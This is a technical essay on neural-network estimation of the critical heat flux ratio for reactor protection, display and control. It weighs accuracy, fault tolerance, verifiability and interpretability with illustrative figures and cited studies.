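The network estimates how close the reactor core is to losing effective cooling at the fuel surface. Its output is the ratio of the critical heat flux, at which cooling breaks down, to the actual heat flux at the hottest point on the fuel. At a ratio of 2, the heat flux could double before cooling failed, and at a ratio of 1 there is no margin. All figures for this network are illustrative.

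### One estimate in three roles

Some plants already calculate this ratio with conventional software. Combustion Engineering's *Functional Design Requirement for a Core Protection Calculator* (1985) describes a protection program that uses it to drive a meter for the operators, block the withdrawal of control rods when the margin becomes small, and trip the reactor when the margin becomes smaller still. Some designs go further than blocking rod withdrawal. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes limitation functions that stop disturbances from pushing the plant past its normal operating limits.

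Combustion Engineering's plants also have a program for the operators, called COLSS. According to NRC's training manual *Core Operating Limit Supervisory System (COLSS)* (2008), the programs are separate because the protection program must be fast and reliable, whereas COLSS can take longer and use sensors that are more accurate but less dependable. Designers make up for the protection program's lower accuracy by biasing it to show less margin than there is. Operators can run the plant without COLSS, but they will probably have to reduce power. Together, the two programs must keep the ratio from falling below 1.2 in any disturbance the plant is expected to experience, and the hypothetical network has the same limit.

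| Requirement | Operator display | Power-limiting control | Reactor trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Within 3% of the true ratio, 95% of the time | Within 5%, with at most one unnecessary power reduction a year | Never more than 8% too high, with at most one spurious trip in ten years |
| Fault tolerance | Blanks the reading, and operators use a conventional calculation | Blocks rod withdrawal and hands over to a conventional controller | Makes the channel vote for a trip |
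| Interpretability | Operators can see which measurement is reducing the margin | Engineers can reconstruct every power reduction afterwards | An assessor can trace the setpoint to a written requirement |
| Real-time performance | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

The accuracy requirements differ in the direction of error they allow as well as the amount. The display should be close to the true value in both directions, but a trip channel can safely underestimate the margin, though this reduces power output somewhat.

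### Waiting for more readings

Averaging several estimates reduces random error but delays detection. Suppose the network produces ten estimates a second, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05. If the errors are independent, averaging *n* estimates reduces the standard deviation to 0.05/√*n*. The designer sets the trip level five standard deviations below the normal ratio to avoid spurious trips.

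When the ratio falls steadily, the average lags behind by (*n* − 1)/2 readings. If the coolant pumps fail and the ratio drops by 0.2 per second, it falls a further 0.01(*n* − 1) during this lag. The normal ratio must therefore exceed the safety limit by at least

0.25/√*n* + 0.01(*n* − 1)

| Readings averaged | Allowance for random error | Fall during the lag | Total margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
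| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Five readings are best for this event. For a slow drift of 0.002 per second, averaging 100 readings would need a margin of only 0.035, compared with 0.11 for five. A display that tracks slow changes should therefore use a much longer window than a trip channel. Combustion Engineering faced a similar problem. Its detailed calculations were too slow for the fastest events, so its engineers added quicker ones to cover them.

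Averaging does not reduce errors that repeat. If the network always reads 4 per cent too high at low flow, the average of 100 readings will also be 4 per cent too high.

Frequent checks also make small error rates important. If the network checks the margin once a second and wrongly reports a problem in 1 check out of 10,000, it will produce about nine false alarms a day. If the margin actually becomes too small once a year, operators will see more than 3,000 false alarms for every real one. In the trip role, a limit of one spurious trip in ten years would allow only one false result in about 315 million checks.

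The designer could require several alarms in a row, but errors tend to persist because the readings change little from one second to the next. If each false result has an even chance of being followed by another, requiring three in a row still leaves about one false alarm a day, compared with about one in 30,000 years if errors were independent. It also adds a two-second delay, which is harmless on a display, but the ratio could fall by 0.4 in that time after a pump failure.

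### Larger networks and more inputs

A larger network can fit more complicated relationships, but proving anything about it is usually harder. The earlier trip network, with four inputs and one layer of 50 units, can have up to 251,176 separate formulas. Doubling the units raises this limit to about 4.1 million, while doubling the inputs instead raises it to about 655 million.

Verification tools avoid checking every formula where they can, but network size still affects the kind of guarantee they give. Kaulen and colleagues report that the winning tool in the 2025 verification competition used an exact solver-based method only for smaller networks. Another tool, NNV, has a conformal prediction method that scales better to large networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

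The more accurate network can therefore be the worse choice for a trip. Suppose a small network has an average error of 4 per cent, and engineers can prove that its estimate is never more than 7 per cent too high. A larger network has an average error of 2 per cent, but the calculated bounds widen with each layer, so engineers can prove only that its estimate is never more than 12 per cent too high. To protect the limit of 1.2, the trip setpoint must be 1.2 × 1.07 = 1.28 for the small network and 1.2 × 1.12 = 1.34 for the larger one. The lower setpoint lets the reactor run closer to the limit, and the larger network also fails the 8 per cent requirement. The larger network would be better for the operator display, where average error matters more.

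Extra inputs can also reduce fault tolerance. If each sensor works 99.9 per cent of the time and sensors fail independently, all ten sensors in a set will be working at once about 99 per cent of the time, but all 40 in a larger set only about 96 per cent. A network that needs all 40 may be more accurate than one that needs ten, but it will be unavailable more often.

### Combining several networks

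Developers can estimate uncertainty by training several networks separately and measuring how much their answers differ. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2025 work on small and analogue computers, describes such ensembles as widely regarded as the best practical method. Ensembles need more storage and computing than a single network. *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) compared ensembles of three and six networks that predict aerodynamic drag. The six-network ensemble had the lowest calibration error overall, but its 90 per cent ranges were not especially accurate. Training and running times grew in proportion to the number of networks.

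If each network takes 5 milliseconds, five run in sequence take 25 milliseconds. Running them in parallel on five processors brings the time back to about 5 milliseconds, but more processors can then fail. If each processor is out of service 0.1 per cent of the time, at least one of the five is out of service about 0.5 per cent of the time.

The delay from estimating uncertainty matters little for small networks. *Native Fortran Implementation of TensorFlow-Trained Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for a Bayesian network, which estimates uncertainty by running repeatedly with slightly different random weights. On a simple test function, an ordinary network took about 7 microseconds per prediction, while the Bayesian network took 0.76 milliseconds for 100 runs. That is about 110 times as long, but still a very small part of a half-second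 deadline. The extra time matters more in a simulation that calls the network millions of times.

Uncertainty estimates can also come with lower accuracy. When Furlong and colleagues predicted critical heat flux, the Bayesian network had a relative error of 3.05 per cent, compared with 2.18 per cent for the ordinary network. A Bayesian network also samples its weights at random, which conflicts with the requirement that software in the top safety class be deterministic. A designer could avoid this by storing a fixed set of 100 weight samples, which would in effect create an ensemble.

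Combining networks makes some proofs much harder, but not all. If engineers prove that the output of each of five networks is never more than 7 per cent too high, the average of the five outputs can't be more than 7 per cent too high. Proving that the networks will disagree whenever they are wrong is much harder, because the proof must cover all five at once and needs a specification of the right answer.

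### Rejecting unfamiliar conditions

A filter that rejects unfamiliar inputs protects against some wrong estimates, but it may make the network unavailable during an accident. Figures in *Improvement of the Critical Heat Flux Correlation using Symbolic Regression* (Lee and Lee, 2026) show how this could happen. The paper studies the W-3 correlation, a formula engineers have used for decades to predict critical heat flux in pressurized water reactors.

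| Condition | Pressure (megapascals) | Coolant flow (tonnes per square metre per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | About 15.5 | About 3.5 |
| Loss of flow or a small leak | 5.5–10 | Below 1.0 |
| Original range of the W-3 formula | 6.9–15.9 | 1.36–6.78 |

If a network had the same valid range, a strict filter would accept it in normal operation and reject it in all of these accident conditions. The rejection would be justified, because the W-3 formula's typical error rises from 25.7 per cent within its range to 32.3 per cent in the wider range that Lee and Lee tested. The formula also tends to overpredict critical heat flux at low pressure, which would make the fuel look safer than it is.

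A network could be available 99.9 per cent of the time and still be unavailable during every accident, so a supplier's availability figure can hide this problem.

After a rejection, display software can withdraw the reading, as COLSS does when it has too few good inputs and no substitute. A trip channel could count the rejection as a vote to trip, at the risk of spurious trips. It could instead switch to a conventional calculation, but that calculation would then have to protect the reactor in the most difficult conditions. The network would mainly help in normal operation, where a more accurate estimate might allow the reactor to run at higher power.

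### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that engineers do not always have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, though many assume they do. The argument mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables of clearly defined quantities such as pressure and flow. On such data, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones once developers have prepared the data properly.

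Rudin's best evidence comes from a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City. Performance varied by at most 1 per cent between algorithms on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained much more by using readable models to find mistakes in the data, then correcting those mistakes and retraining. Their most accurate models were simple ones developed in this way. A readable model could similarly help nuclear engineers notice faulty sensor records.

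Rudin also argues against adding an explanation to an opaque model. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, developers could use it instead of the model, so any simplified explanation must be wrong for some inputs. The 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* adds that when something looks wrong, engineers may struggle to tell whether the fault lies in the model or the explanation.

Rudin concedes that readable models can take more effort and computing to develop. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce especially simple models took significantly longer to train. This is a weak objection to readable models in nuclear work, because the developer does the extra work before the model enters service.

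Critics have stronger evidence on accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measured how often a model ranks a positive case above a negative one. An opaque model scored 0.917 and a readable one 0.900, which the paper describes as a real loss. *XNNTab* (2025) found much larger differences on some of its seven datasets. On one, a logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.358, compared with 0.974 for the best opaque model. But a decision tree scored 0.932 and a network designed to be readable scored 0.955, so most of the gap came from the choice of readable model.

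*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains one cause of these differences. Additive models, which calculate a separate effect for each input and add these effects together, lose accuracy when many inputs interact. They remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Interactions matter for boiling because the effect of pressure depends on how much steam is already present.

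A model with a readable form may still be hard to understand. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites a study in two areas of public policy that found readable models were not necessarily more explainable than opaque ones. *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers lack an objective measure of interpretability, which makes claims on either side of this question hard to test.

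### Comparisons on nuclear data

*Opening the Black-Box* (Panczyk, Erdem and Radaideh, 2025) compares ordinary neural networks with readable formulas on eight nuclear datasets. The formulas come from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each connection applies an adjustable curve to its input. After training, software replaces the curves with standard functions, such as logarithms, to produce a formula.

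For critical heat flux, the formula's average error was 7.09 per cent and the ordinary network's was 1.49 per cent. The formula also left about 14 times as much of the variation in the data unexplained, although Panczyk and colleagues call the network's advantage slight because the network explained 99.9 per cent of the variation and the formula 99.0 per cent. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95 per cent rule described earlier would limit the hottest rod to about 78 per cent of the critical value predicted by the formula but 96 per cent of the value predicted by the network, a difference that would matter to a plant owner.

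The results on other datasets were more favourable to the formulas. For heat conduction in fuel, the formula had an average error of 0.57 per cent and the network 0.70 per cent. On a dataset for light water reactors, the network explained more of the variation than the formula in four of the five outputs and less in the fifth.

Panczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for critical heat flux was also longer and harder to understand than W-3. An assessor could in principle follow every step but would struggle to find a physical meaning for terms such as an inverse tangent of steam content.

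Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Modeling of Critical Heat Flux via Interpretable Symbolic Regression*, report a better result for the readable approach. Their Kolmogorov–Arnold network had lower errors than three other kinds of network, and the formula they extracted from it kept most of this accuracy. This is weaker evidence than showing that the formula itself outperformed the other networks.

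The conflict therefore exists for some nuclear tasks, but engineers can't assume its existence or size for any given task. They have to compare a well-developed readable model with an opaque one on the same data, and express the difference in terms that matter to the plant, such as the trip setpoint.

### Where the requirements help one another

Lee and Lee made the W-3 formula both simpler and more accurate by keeping four of its five terms and using an automatic search to find a simpler expression for the fifth. The typical error fell from 25.7 to 19.8 per cent within the formula's original range and from 32.3 to 26.6 per cent outside it. These errors are still large, but the result shows that a more accurate model need not be more complicated.

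Hybrid models, in which a network corrects an established formula, can offer similar benefits. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) presents this approach partly as a way to make predictions easier to interpret. A correction network with three inputs (power, flow and inlet temperature) and ten units would need only 40 multiplications, so its running time would be negligible. It would have at most 176 formulas, so engineers could check them all.

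The designer can also limit the correction to suit each role. Suppose the established formula is never more than 5 per cent too high. If the network can change the result by up to 10 per cent in either direction, the estimate could be 15.5 per cent too high (1.05 × 1.10 = 1.155), which is too much for a trip channel. If the network can only lower the result, the estimate is never more than 5 per cent too high. The display could allow corrections in both directions.

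Physical knowledge can make a proof easier too. Engineers expect the margin to shrink when power rises, flow falls or the inlet water gets hotter. If the designer builds the model to always follow these rules, its smallest estimate in any operating range occurs at the highest power, lowest flow and highest inlet temperature. One calculation there gives the lower bound for the whole range, and one at the opposite extreme gives the upper bound. The same method shows how far sensor errors could shift the estimate. A reviewer can also check the rules against familiar physics.

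A short, readable formula can still be unsafe, so engineers need to test it and set limits on its use. One term in W-3, for example, contains an exponential that magnifies small changes in pressure and steam content, and the formula can give physically impossible results outside its intended range.

### Setting priorities by role

A standard could help designers settle these conflicts by setting minimum requirements for each role and stating which quality matters most among the designs that meet them. For a trip, this might be the smallest provable overestimate, and for a display, the smallest average error. Requiring the highest possible accuracy, fault tolerance, interpretability and speed would give designers no way to settle them. The IAEA's general preference for explainability over predictive accuracy is not enough, because designers can't use it to choose between two readable models.

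Minimum requirements are safer than one combined score, because with a combined score excellent accuracy could make up for a missed deadline. A combined score can still help compare designs that meet every minimum. Rudin describes a method that minimises a model's error rate plus λ times its size, where size might be the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, removing one rule is worth up to one percentage point of extra training error. A standard could recommend a higher λ for a trip channel than for a display.

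Rudin also proposes that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. This would suit nuclear regulation because an assessor could see how much accuracy the plant gains from the opaque model. The supplier would have to make a serious attempt at the readable model, since a comparison with a badly designed one would prove little.

Different priorities may lead a plant to use separate components for separate roles, as Combustion Engineering did, but this can add manual work for operators. According to the NRC, COLSS and the protection program don't communicate, because only the protection program is safety-related. Operators must therefore enter by hand a value that describes how unevenly power is spread around the core, and update it in both programs when it changes.
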